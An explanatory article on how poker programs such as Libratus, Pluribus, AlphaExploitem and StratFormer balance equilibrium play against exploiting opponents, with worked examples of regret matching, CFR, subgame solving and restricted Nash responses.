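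A simple way to combine the two sources is to treat the equilibrium as a set of earlier observations. In the bluffing example, the caller should call half the time, so the equilibrium could count as 20 earlier decisions, 10 of them calls. If the real caller then calls 12 of 30 bets, the estimate is (10 + 12)/(20 + 30) = 44%, between the equilibrium rate of 50% and the observed rate of 40%. As observations accumulate, the estimate approaches the observed rate. In situations that have never come up, the estimate is the equilibrium rate.

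A cautious model can still lead to extreme play. If the opponent's estimated calling rate is 44%, a bluff earns 12 on average, and the best response is to bluff with every losing hand. At 49%, a bluff earns only 2, but the best response is the same. Close to equilibrium, a slight change in the model can turn a balanced strategy into an extreme one, so a few misleading observations can expose the program to large losses. Methods that limit this risk have to restrict the response as well as the model.

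According to Ganzfried and Sun (2016), the 2011 method exploited weak programs in limit Texas hold'em. That game is much larger than Leduc, but weak programs tend to make large, steady mistakes that are easier to detect than a person's.

Progress after these early programs was slow. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) describes the effectiveness of opponent modelling in games with hidden information as "quite limited" so far.

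### Neural networks that read past hands

Two programs from 2026, AlphaExploitem and StratFormer, learn how to adapt to an opponent instead of following a hand-written method. Both use a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, which can relate events that are far apart in a record.

AlphaExploitem receives its own cards, the betting in the current hand and a record of every earlier hand against the same opponent, including any cards the opponent showed. One part of its neural network condenses each past hand into a list of numbers, and another part combines those lists into a description of the match so far. The network then outputs a probability for each action.

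It learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that paid well. Its training opponents come from three groups:

- a league of its strongest earlier versions;
- hand-written weak players, such as a "calling station" that calls too much and a "maniac" that raises almost every time;
- a wider collection of its earlier versions, some of them flawed.

*AlphaExploitem* reports results for two small games, Leduc poker and three-card Kuhn poker. The table compares the program's average winnings with those of an equilibrium strategy, and includes a test in which the researchers hid the record of past hands from the trained network. The last column shows the average winnings of a perfect best response to each opponent, calculated from the values listed in the paper.

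| Opponents | With past hands | Past hands hidden | Equilibrium play | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, used in training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, unfamiliar | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, used in training | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, unfamiliar | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

*Average chips won per hand*

In both games, AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much as equilibrium play, but most of its advantage disappeared without the record of past hands. The network was therefore adapting during the match, not just using one strategy that beats weak players in general. The paper also claims that the network without its record still beat equilibrium play against both groups of Leduc opponents, but in the reported results it did slightly worse than equilibrium play against the unfamiliar group.

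AlphaExploitem won slightly more from unfamiliar Leduc opponents than from those it had trained against, which the paper takes as a sign that it learned general features of weak play. But the unfamiliar opponents also made costlier mistakes, so there was more to win from them. It captured about 72% of the possible winnings from its training opponents and 60% from the unfamiliar ones. In Kuhn poker, the share fell from more than 90% to about half. AlphaExploitem still adapted to new opponents, but less fully than the raw winnings suggest.

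The unfamiliar opponents were also fairly similar to the familiar ones. In Leduc, they were variations and new combinations of the styles used in training. One Kuhn opponent alternated between two styles every 50 hands, but none of the test opponents changed its play in response to AlphaExploitem.

StratFormer, by Caen and colleagues, receives a more processed record. Its network gets 25 numbers every time either player has to act. Nine describe the current hand, such as the program's own card, the public card and the size of the pot, and one shows whose turn it is. The other 15 are running rates at which the opponent has folded, called and raised in five contexts, such as when facing a raise.

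Its training has three stages:

1. The network learns to copy an equilibrium strategy, until it agrees with that strategy on 96% of actions.
2. It plays the equilibrium strategy, with some random actions mixed in, and learns to predict what each opponent will do next.
3. It learns to copy the best response to each training opponent. The researchers can calculate this exactly because they know the opponent's strategy. In a real match the network has to work from observed play.

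In the last stage, the training target mixes the best response with equilibrium play. The weight on equilibrium play depends on the opponent's exploitability ε, measured in big blinds per hand:

λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40)

The weight is 0.175 for an opponent with an exploitability of 0.20. It is zero for an exploitability of 0.40 or above, and the network then copies only the best response. The formula makes the program play cautiously when it has little to gain from exploiting an opponent.

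StratFormer's opponents are copies of the equilibrium strategy, altered only in situations where the equilibrium mixes several actions. For example, an altered player may call too often. Like constant callers in Kuhn poker, these players don't lose anything by their mistakes against an equilibrium opponent. Equilibrium play therefore broke even on average against the 12 test opponents, whereas it clearly beat AlphaExploitem's blundering opponents. This makes StratFormer's test a better measure of the advantage specific to exploitative play.

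On identical deals, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play. Most of that gain came from one opponent, an extreme maniac, against whom it won 0.821 more. Without this opponent, the average gain is 0.041. StratFormer did better than equilibrium play against eight of the 12 opponents, and seven of those gains exceeded the paper's margins of error. However, those margins are based on three trials per opponent, and a standard correction for so few trials would roughly double them, leaving five gains that still exceed them.

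StratFormer did worst against an opponent who called somewhat too often, earning 0.171 less than equilibrium play. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folded, which is the costly mistake in the bluffing example. Against an opponent who called even more often, it gained almost nothing. The network had learned to predict opponents' actions, but it did not always choose the right response to its predictions.

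StratFormer had not trained against any of the 12 test opponents, but the same procedure generated both them and the 50 training opponents. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well it would exploit an opponent with a different kind of weakness.

StratFormer earned 0.050 less per hand against an equilibrium opponent than equilibrium play did, and AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against one in Leduc. Caen and colleagues present this as evidence of safety, but an equilibrium opponent does not try to exploit anyone, so a small loss to it does not show how much an opponent that did try could win.

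Leduc has 936 distinct decision situations, a tiny fraction of the number in heads-up limit hold'em. StratFormer's training depends on exact best responses, which Caen and colleagues consider infeasible to compute with their method in larger games such as Texas hold'em. AlphaExploitem's researchers expect that suitable weak opponents would be harder to write for larger games. Neither program played against people in these tests.

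### Language models at poker

General-purpose language models can also play poker from written descriptions of each situation. *AlphaExploitem* cites the *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, published in early 2026, as evidence that such models struggle to match specialised poker programs, especially against equilibrium play. This is evidence about playing strength, and a model that loses to an equilibrium program could still learn to exploit a weaker opponent.

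In Caroline Wang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiment, the language models that outplayed people had a complete record of past rounds. A record of poker hands would leave out most of the folded cards, so the models' skill may not carry over to poker.

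## How Libratus and Pluribus beat professionals without modelling them

The first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em were Libratus, which won a two-player match in 2017, and Pluribus, which won at six-player tables in 2019. Both computed their strategies by playing against themselves, using a method called counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), and did not try to learn how the professionals played.

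### Regret matching

CFR extends a simpler method called regret matching, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. After every round, a player works out how much more or less each alternative move would have earned and adds the difference to a running total for that move, called its regret. In the next round, the player chooses among the moves with positive regret, each with a probability proportional to its regret. If no move has positive regret, the player chooses uniformly at random from all moves.

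*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives an example from rock-paper-scissors. A player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, which is 1 point better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 points better. In the next round the player chooses scissors and loses to rock.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrets from playing rock against paper | 0 | 1 | 2 |
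| Probabilities for the next round | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regrets from playing scissors against rock | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regrets | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probabilities for the round after that | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Regret matching can learn to exploit a fixed opponent. Against someone who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, the player's average strategy approaches always playing paper, the best response. But an opponent who knows the method can calculate the same regrets, see which move the player currently favours and counter it. To avoid this, Neller and Lanctot run regret matching for both sides in simulated games and keep only the average strategy. The probabilities swing erratically from round to round, but in a two-player zero-sum game the averages approach an equilibrium.

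The reason follows from the definition of regret. Let *ū* be the first player's average payoff in the simulated games, and suppose that neither player's average regret exceeds ε. The best fixed strategy would then have earned the first player at most *ū* + ε against the second player's average strategy, so the value of the game, *v*, cannot exceed *ū* + ε. In the same way, no fixed strategy could have held the first player's average strategy below *ū* − ε. Therefore

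exploitability of the first player's average strategy ≤ (*ū* + ε) − (*ū* − ε) = 2ε

Regret matching drives average regret towards zero as the number of rounds grows. If average regret falls to 0.01 points per round, even a perfectly informed opponent can gain at most 0.02 points per round.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

A hand of poker involves a series of decisions, so CFR keeps separate regrets for each situation a player can face, defined by the player's own cards and everything both sides can see. CFR dates from 2007, according to the short history of poker programs in *SpinGPT* (2025). Libratus and Pluribus used a faster version called Monte Carlo CFR, which works through a random sample of hands:

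1. The program deals a hand and selects one player to update. In the first hand, everyone chooses actions uniformly at random.
2. At each of the selected player's decisions, the program tries every available action and follows each one to the end of the hand. At the other players' decisions, it draws one action from their current strategies.
3. It averages the payoffs at each decision, weighting each action by its current probability. It then adds the difference between each action's payoff and this average to that action's regret.
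4. It sets new probabilities in proportion to the positive regrets, selects another player and deals again.

The regrets are "counterfactual" because they include the payoffs of actions the player did not take. The program can calculate those payoffs because it controls every player.

Kuhn poker, the three-card game, shows how the numbers change. Suppose the program is updating the second player, who holds the queen and faces a bet. Folding loses one chip. Calling loses two if the bettor has the king and wins two if the bettor has the jack. At first, the player folds and calls equally often.

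In the first simulated hand, the bettor has the king. The average payoff is −1.5, so folding gets a regret of +0.5 and calling gets −0.5. Only folding has a positive regret, so the player now folds every time. In the next such hand, the bettor is bluffing with the jack. The average payoff is −1 and calling would have won 2, so the regret for calling rises by 3 to +2.5. The player now folds one time in six and calls otherwise.

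Because the second player calls so often, bluffing becomes unprofitable. The first player's regrets then shift its strategy towards bluffing less, which makes calling less attractive. Over many hands, the second player's average strategy approaches the equilibrium, which is to call a third of the time. The program needs no information about how any person plays.

In 2015 the program Cepheus used a version of CFR to compute a strategy very close to equilibrium for heads-up limit hold'em. No-limit hold'em has too many decision points for a computer to go through even once.

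### Libratus's blueprint strategy

Libratus instead applied CFR to a simplified version of no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm (2017) call the result a blueprint strategy in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. They simplified the game in two ways:

- **Bet sizes.** A player can bet any whole number of dollars up to $20,000, but a bet of $101 is hardly different from one of $100. The simplified game allowed only a limited choice of sizes, mostly simple fractions or multiples of the pot.
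- **Cards.** The blueprint treated similar hands as identical in the last two betting rounds. It sorted 55 million possible hands on the turn into 2.5 million groups, and 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million groups. It did not group hands in the first two rounds.

Brown and Sandholm also sped up CFR about threefold by often skipping actions with very negative regrets.

The blueprint was not much stronger than earlier programs. It lost to Baby Tartanian8, the leading program of 2016, by 8 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 15. One weakness was its limited set of bet sizes. If the simplified game includes bets of $100 and $200, a program that rounds a bet of $150 to either one may respond badly, and an opponent can choose such bets deliberately. Grouping similar hands together was another weakness, because small differences between hands can decide large pots.

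### Solving subgames during play

Libratus therefore followed the blueprint only early in a hand. When it reached the turn, or sooner if no further bets were possible, it computed a new, more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. This remaining part, called a subgame, includes every pair of cards either player could hold at that point. Libratus no longer grouped hands in these calculations. If its opponent then bet an amount the new strategy did not cover, Libratus added that exact amount and solved the rest of the hand again.

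A program cannot solve a poker subgame in isolation, because the right play depends on which hands the opponent would have reached it with. Earlier programs assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point. This assumption is an opponent model, even though it isn't based on data about any opponent. A real opponent can exploit it by playing differently.

Libratus's main method avoids the assumption by giving the simulated opponent an extra option. For each hand the opponent could hold, the program looks up how much the opponent would earn with it under the blueprint. The opponent can take that amount or play out the subgame. The program looks for a strategy that makes taking the amount the better choice with every hand.

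Suppose the blueprint value is 30 chips for an opponent with a strong hand and −20 for one with a weak hand. One new strategy would hold the strong hand to 24 and the weak hand to −22, improvements of 6 and 2. Another would hold them to 26 and −24, an improvement of 4 for each. Libratus's method picks the second strategy because its smallest improvement is larger. The opponent does worse than under the blueprint with either hand, so it does not matter how they chose which hands to play.

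The blueprint values are estimates. Brown and Sandholm prove that if none is wrong by more than Δ, the method produces a strategy at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one available for the subgames. They also measured exploitability in three smaller versions of hold'em, where they could calculate it exactly. The table uses their terms, "unsafe" for the older method and "safe" for the newer one.

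| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe subgame solving | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe subgame solving | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

*Exploitability in mbb per hand*

Assuming that the opponent followed the blueprint gave the best result in one of the three games, but in another it made the program almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint. The safe method reduced exploitability in all three. In a separate test, the opponent could use a bet size missing from the simplified game. Exploitability was 1,465 mbb when the program rounded that bet, and 119 mbb when it solved the subgame again with the safe method.

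Libratus used the unsafe method when it first reached the turn, because that method often works well in practice and needs less advance computation. It used the safe method after that. The theorem therefore does not cover everything Libratus did.

Subgame solving accounted for most of Libratus's advantage over Baby Tartanian8. The full program won by 63 mbb, with a margin of error of 28, while the blueprint alone lost by 8.

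When Libratus began solving subgames in a hand, it also raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8%. Its opponents therefore kept facing slightly different bets, which made its play harder to study.

### The self-improver

In the early rounds, Libratus relied on the blueprint and rounded unfamiliar bets, so the professionals could look for bet sizes it handled badly. Between sessions, a third part of Libratus used data from its opponents to improve the blueprint.

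Each night, the self-improver examined the four professionals' bets from the first betting round and selected three sizes, favouring those that were common and far from any size in the blueprint. For example, if the blueprint covered bets of $200 and $300 and the professionals often bet $250, Libratus would add $250 to the simplified game and compute an equilibrium strategy for the hands that followed. If the calculation was accurate enough by morning, Libratus used the new strategy that day.

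The self-improver mainly recorded how often the professionals chose a bet size, such as $250, then calculated how to respond to a player who used that size well. The response would therefore work against anyone who made the same bet. An opponent model would instead estimate which hands the professionals held when they bet $250, or how often they would fold to a raise. Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* describes the self-improver's approach as moving closer to equilibrium, whereas earlier learning programs adapted to a particular opponent.

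Brown and Sandholm write that "to a first approximation" Libratus did not exploit its opponents. They describe one partial exception in how the self-improver calculated its repairs. One version of the calculation let the simulated opponent choose between the new bet size and a standard one. Another left out the standard size, and so assumed that the opponent always used the new size when betting.

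The second version depends on how the actual opponent tends to bet. A player who bets $250 with every playable hand could have strong or weak cards after that bet, and a response designed for that player could lose heavily to one who bets $250 only with their best hands. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this version could be seen as "more risky and even exploitative". Libratus used such a repair only if the opponent chose that bet size most of the time. This is a narrow form of opponent modelling, because it concerns only bet sizes at certain points in the first betting round.

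News reports during and after the match often gave the impression that Libratus was learning how its opponents played. Jimmy Chou, one of the professionals, told SiliconANGLE (2017) that "it learns from us and the weakness disappears the next day". Some players wondered whether the developers were changing the program at night. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, wrote that Libratus learned from the previous day's play and changed unproductive strategies.

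Chou's description is accurate if the weakness is Libratus's own. The professionals showed the program where to look for gaps in its strategy, but it found the solutions through self-play. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* quotes Sandholm describing the daily improvement as "fixing holes in our own strategy". The Tribune-Review's *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* makes the same distinction.

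### The match against four specialists

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. Its opponents, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialised in heads-up no-limit hold'em. They shared $200,000 in prize money. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest depended on how much better each did than the worst performer.

Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand, a total of $1,766,250 in play money. Professionals typically hope to win about 50 mbb per hand from an opponent, so this was a very large margin. Libratus also finished ahead of each professional individually.

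Brown and Sandholm give a *p*-value of 0.0002, meaning that a program with no advantage would do at least this well about once in 5,000 matches. That implies a standard error of about 40 mbb, so Libratus's true advantage could plausibly have been between 70 and 225 mbb. The calculation treats the hands as independent and identically distributed. Brown and Sandholm call this assumption "not entirely inappropriate" because both sides adapted during the match, but adaptation is what makes the assumption doubtful. The error is probably small, however, because most of the variation in poker results comes from the cards, which are independent from hand to hand.

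The professionals had ample opportunity to model Libratus, since each played 30,000 hands against it and they studied the hands together in the evenings. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they began betting more aggressively early in hands, probably to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus recalculated its strategy.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*, Kim said that people usually use one or two bet sizes in a situation, whereas Libratus used perhaps 10 or 15. Some of those sizes had not made sense to him before the match. The professionals found gaps in Libratus's play, but its self-improver closed some of them overnight. The paper does not report how Libratus would have done without these repairs, so it is unclear how much they added to its winning margin.

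DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and its partners, also beat professionals at this game around the same time. Like Libratus, it recalculated its strategy during each hand, but in the first two rounds it used a neural network to estimate the value of positions instead of calculating to the end of the hand. Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in the heads-up game.

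### Pluribus

With more than two players, CFR is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but Brown and Sandholm used it for Pluribus anyway.

Pluribus started by playing at random against copies of itself and used no records of human games. Those random early hands produce misleading regrets, so early in training Pluribus gave each round of learning more weight than the one before. After 100 rounds, the first round has 1% of the influence in ordinary CFR and about 0.02% in Pluribus's version.

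Pluribus's blueprint took eight days and 12,400 processor-core hours to compute on a single 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent at 2019 prices. Libratus used about 25 million core hours in total, including its calculations during the match, according to Communications of the ACM.

Pluribus followed the blueprint in the first betting round unless an opponent's bet differed too much from the sizes the blueprint covered. In that case, and in all later rounds, it searched for a better strategy before acting. With six players, calculating every possibility to the end of the hand, as Libratus did, would have required too much computation, so Pluribus looked ahead a limited distance and estimated what would happen afterwards.

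Chess programs also look ahead a limited distance and then estimate who is winning. That method fails in games with hidden information, as Brown and Sandholm show with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first but keeps the choice secret. Suppose the first player is a program that looks one move ahead and scores each move as if the second player will choose uniformly at random. Rock, paper and scissors all score 0, so the program may play rock every time. A real opponent could then switch to paper and win every round.

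Pluribus therefore let every simulated player, including itself, choose among four ways of continuing after the search ended:

- following the blueprint;
- following a version of it that folds more often;
- following a version that calls more often;
- following a version that raises more often.

Pluribus's search lets the simulated players choose whichever of four ways of playing the rest of the hand suits them best, so it favours strategies that hold up when opponents change their play. If Pluribus considered a strategy that bluffed too much, the simulated opponents could call more often, and the search would show that the strategy lost money. The four options are not estimates of how any person plays.

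Pluribus also had to avoid revealing its cards through its bets. Before each action, it calculated what it would do with every hand it could hold, taking into account how likely it was to have reached that point with each one. It then acted on its actual cards.

In the earlier example of a 100-chip bet into a pot of 100, the equilibrium strategy was to bet with every winning hand and half of the losing ones. A program that analysed only its actual cards could not find that proportion.

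This process did not use the opponents' past hands. Pluribus had no information about who it was playing, and two people who made the same bets in the same situation would have faced the same strategy.

### Results at six-player tables

In one of two experiments with Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm had a single copy play 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals each day. The professionals came from a group of 13 that included all four of Libratus's opponents, and each had won more than $1 million at poker. The players divided $50,000 according to their results.

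In the other experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not deliberately work together because they had no information about who the other players were.

| Experiment | Pluribus's win rate (mbb) | Standard error | One-tailed *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies, one professional (combined) | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
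| Elias alone | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson alone | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |

These figures include a correction for luck. The result against Ferguson alone was not statistically significant. Brown and Sandholm suggest that he may have lost less because of luck, skill or his cautious habit of folding in difficult, unfamiliar situations.

The *p*-values come from one-tailed tests, which check only whether Pluribus was winning. A two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would double them. The *p*-value for the experiment against five professionals would then be about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The two experiments together are stronger evidence than either alone, because if Pluribus had only been breaking even, results this good in both would occur about once in 2,500 attempts. The evidence that Pluribus was better than the professionals is therefore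 good, but it is weaker than the evidence for Libratus, and the size of Pluribus's advantage is uncertain.

The professionals could learn from Pluribus's play, but it did not learn from theirs. Each player in the first experiment kept the same alias throughout, so the others could track how that player behaved. However, the line-up changed daily, which limited their opportunities to do so. Pluribus played all 10,000 hands, while the professionals played an average of about 3,800 each. An opponent's habits emerge slowly in poker, so the professionals had little time to find small weaknesses. The experiment shows that Pluribus could beat professionals in their first few thousand hands against it, but doesn't show whether they could have learned to beat it with more play.

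### Where the winnings came from

In hold'em, as in Kuhn poker, some choices lose money against an equilibrium strategy even if the program has not studied the player who makes them.

Suppose the caller in the 100-chip example has a somewhat better hand, which also beats some of the bettor's weaker genuine bets and is ahead half the time. Calling earns 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = 50 chips on average. If the size of the bet intimidates the caller into folding, the bettor gains those 50 chips without knowing that this person folds too often.

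Professionals avoid obvious blunders of this kind in familiar situations, but self-play produced situations that they had rarely studied. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, note that Libratus made aggressive "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which were not part of top-level play at the time. An overbet changes how strong a hand the opponent needs to call, and a player who relies on habits from smaller bets may misjudge this. *AI Finds A Way* presents Libratus alongside programs trained by deep reinforcement learning, but Libratus used CFR and subgame solving, and its paper describes no neural network.

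Pluribus also departed from conventional advice by often starting a round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call, which many players consider a mistake. But it gave up "limping" (entering a hand by only matching the big blind) except from the small blind, and most professionals also avoid limping.

At a six-player table, one professional's error may benefit another professional instead of Pluribus. The experiments with one human against five copies of Pluribus are easier to interpret, because whatever the human lost went to Pluribus. If all six players had used the same strategy, each would have broken even on average as the deal moved around the table, so the 32 mbb per hand that Elias and Ferguson together lost came from playing differently from the copies.

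Some errors, such as calling too often with middling hands, lose no money against equilibrium play, so Libratus did not profit from them, although an exploitative program could have.

### The case against exploitation

Brown and Sandholm chose not to pursue those extra winnings, mainly because an opponent can change strategy and take advantage of a program that is trying to exploit them. This was a danger in the Libratus match, where four experts compared notes every evening and looked for patterns. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that a family of cautious methods can limit the danger.

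Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus's blueprint against Baby Tartanian8, a program that did not adapt to its opponent. When they removed actions that the blueprint rarely chose in the last two rounds, its result improved from a loss of 8 mbb to a win of 18 mbb, although the margins of error overlap. They warn that removing these actions also makes the program more predictable and therefore more exploitable. They did not remove them in the last two rounds when Libratus played people.

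Their other objection, that existing methods of exploitation need too many hands, applies well to Pluribus. It played only a few thousand hands against each professional, and players at a six-player table fold many of those early.

The objection is weaker for Libratus, which played 30,000 hands against each opponent. That would have been enough to measure common habits, such as how often someone folds to a large bet on the river. But the professionals changed their play during the match, so the early data would gradually have become misleading. Vexbot also needed several thousand hands to find the weaknesses of a program that never changed, and that was in limit hold'em, which has far fewer situations than no-limit.

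Repairing a program's own strategy also helps it against every opponent. A better response to a $250 bet works against both Dong Kim and Jason Les, while a model of Kim's habits is of little help against Les.

These arguments explain why equilibrium play was a sensible choice, but nobody ran an exploitative version of either program against the same professionals. Such a version might have won more, or it might have lost everything it gained. The results show that a program can beat experts without modelling them, but they provide little evidence about play against weaker opponents, from whom Vexbot won far more than an equilibrium-style program did.

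The safety argument is also weaker for Pluribus, because its strategy had no safety guarantee in the first place. Brown and Sandholm suggest that a similar lack of guarantees may explain why people later learned to beat programs that play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2.

### Results since 2019

Later equilibrium-style programs are much stronger than the competition programs of the 2010s. GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training software, has a program that combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with neural networks and computes its strategy during play. The company's own *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) calls it the strongest program for no-limit hold'em and reports that in 2022 it beat Slumbot, the 2018 competition champion, by 194 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands, with a margin of error of 41. This win rate can't be compared with Libratus's lower one against the four specialists,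 because Slumbot and the professionals make different mistakes.

Exploitative play has had some success against ordinary players. *Playing the Player* (2025) describes Patrick, a program built to find and exploit human weaknesses, which won a statistically significant amount over more than 64,000 hands of online poker. The blinds were one and two cents, usually the lowest stakes available, and games at that level attract many beginners. The trial therefore supports exploitation against weak opponents, but it does not test Brown and Sandholm's reasons for avoiding exploitation against experts.

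Programs that use language models have also begun to compete publicly. In June 2026, dev.fun (2026), a company that runs contests between AI agents, began a six-player no-limit tournament with more than 30,000 registered programs. The best were due to play the professionals Tom Dwan and Daniel Cates at the end of that month. The programs could use memory, poker-solving software and methods for adapting to opponents, so a win alone would not be enough to tell whether it came from equilibrium play or exploitation. A single final would also probably be too short to separate skill from luck.

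## Exploiting an opponent at limited risk

Brown and Sandholm avoided exploitation mainly because an opponent can exploit the program in return. Several methods reduce this risk by exploiting the opponent only partly, which also reduces the profit. They start with a model of the opponent and limit how much the program can lose if the model is wrong.

The simplest compromise is to toss a weighted coin before each game to decide whether to play a best response to the model or an equilibrium strategy. Using the best response half as often halves both the profit and the exploitability. Johanson and Bowling (2009) treat this method as a baseline in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, and better methods earn more for the same risk.

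### The restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, imagine an opponent who follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays whatever hurts the program most. The program's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called the restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0 and a best response to the model when *p* is 1.

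Take the opponent modelled as playing rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, so a strategy that gains *G* per round against the model and has exploitability *E* earns an average of

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *E*

in the modified game. Three strategies matter here:

| Probability that the opponent follows the model | Restricted Nash response | Gain against the model | Exploitability |
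|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | paper two thirds, rock one third | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

At *p* = 0.75, for example, uniform play earns 0, the mixture of paper and rock earns 0.125 − 0.083 = 0.042, and always-paper loses 0.0625. The mixture earns more than uniform play when *p*/6 exceeds (1 − *p*)/3, which means *p* is above 2/3. Always-paper earns more than the mixture when *p* is above 8/9.

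The rock in the mixture protects against scissors, which beats paper, and it breaks even against the modelled opponent. With the coin-toss method, playing paper a third of the time and choosing uniformly among the three moves otherwise also has an exploitability of 1/3. But it gains only 1/12 per round, half as much as the restricted response, because it sometimes plays scissors, which loses on average to the modelled opponent.

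The imaginary opponent has to be able to respond to the program. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) points out that a best response to a fixed blend of the model and equilibrium play does not solve the same problem. In rock-paper-scissors, if the model plays rock too often, the best response to the blend is always-paper even when the model makes up only 1% of it, because every move breaks even against the equilibrium play that makes up the rest.

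Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted response does. Such a strategy would earn more whenever the opponent followed the model and at least as much in the worst case, so it would earn more in the modified game. That is impossible because the restricted response already earns the most possible in that game. The proof does not specify *p*, so in practice a designer can try several values and keep one whose exploitability is tolerable.

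### Results in limit hold'em

For poker, Johanson and colleagues began each simulated hand with a hidden random draw that forced the opponent to follow the model with probability *p*. They then solved a simplified version of heads-up limit hold'em with CFR, which took less than a day on one processor. They chose *p* separately for each opponent so that the response was exploitable by about 100 mbb in the simplified game.

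The table compares these responses with a near-equilibrium program and with approximate best responses. All seven opponents were programs. PsOpti4 is sold as Sparbot, and A60 and A80 were failed attempts to build exploitative players.

| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Restricted response | Approximate best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 |
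| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 |
| S1239 | 70 | 111 | 106 |
| S2298 | 17 | 31 | 33 |

*Win rate in mbb per hand*

The restricted responses won between 1.6 and 7 times as much as near-equilibrium play. They won nearly as much as the best responses against the stronger opponents, but missed most of the available profit against A60 and A80 because of the safety limit. Against S1239, the restricted response won slightly more than the best response, which is possible because the best responses were approximations that used a sampled model and a simplified game.

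The best responses did badly against opponents they weren't designed to beat. The response to A60 lost to every other program, by between 305 and 701 mbb. The restricted response to A60 lost to four of them, but never by more than 45 mbb.

A restricted response is still only worth using if its model roughly fits the opponent. Johanson and colleagues played each of the seven restricted responses against all seven opponents and the near-equilibrium program. The restricted responses won 56 mbb on average, the same as near-equilibrium play against those opponents, while the best responses lost 63 mbb on average. Choosing a restricted response at random would have gained nothing over near-equilibrium play, but it would have avoided the heavy losses of a best response used against the wrong opponent.

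During matches of 1,000 hands, one program chose among four restricted responses based on their results so far. It won more than near-equilibrium play did against two competition programs that none of the four responses targeted. A version that chose among four best responses did poorly against the same two programs.

The models in these experiments usually came from five million observed hands, and Johanson and colleagues put the minimum for reasonable results at about one million. Vexbot's most persistent human opponent played 3,739 hands.

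### Trusting the model where it has data

A restricted response relies equally on every part of the model, even though some situations appear thousands of times in the observed hands and others never appear. Johanson and Bowling showed the effect against an opponent similar to Orange, an overly aggressive program that was still close to equilibrium. A perfect response in their simplified game could win only 28 mbb from it. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising *p* made the restricted response more exploitable and less profitable. Even with a million hands, high values of *p* reduced its winnings from the real opponent while increasing its winnings from the model.

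Their data-biased response sets a separate level of trust for each situation. One version uses the formula

trust = *P*max × *n*/(*n* + *s*)

where *n* is the number of times the program has seen the opponent act in that situation, *s* is a constant that controls how quickly trust grows, and *P*max is an upper limit. The imaginary opponent follows the model with this probability and is otherwise free. In a situation the program has never seen, *n* is 0 and the opponent is completely free, so the program prepares for the worst.

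In the earlier bluffing example, a bluff breaks even when the opponent calls half the time. Suppose the opponent has called 12 of 30 bets, *s* is 20 and *P*max is 1. Trust is then 30/50, or 0.6. The model fixes 60% of the opponent's behaviour, which contributes 24 percentage points to the calling rate (60% of the observed 40%). The opponent may do anything with the rest, so the calling rate could be anywhere from 24% to 64%.

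That range includes 50%, so the program keeps to the equilibrium strategy and bluffs with half its losing hands. If the opponent continues to call 40% of bets, the top of the range falls below 50% after 100 decisions, and the program starts bluffing with every losing hand. The simpler method, which counts the equilibrium as 20 earlier decisions, would have made that change after the first 30 bets.

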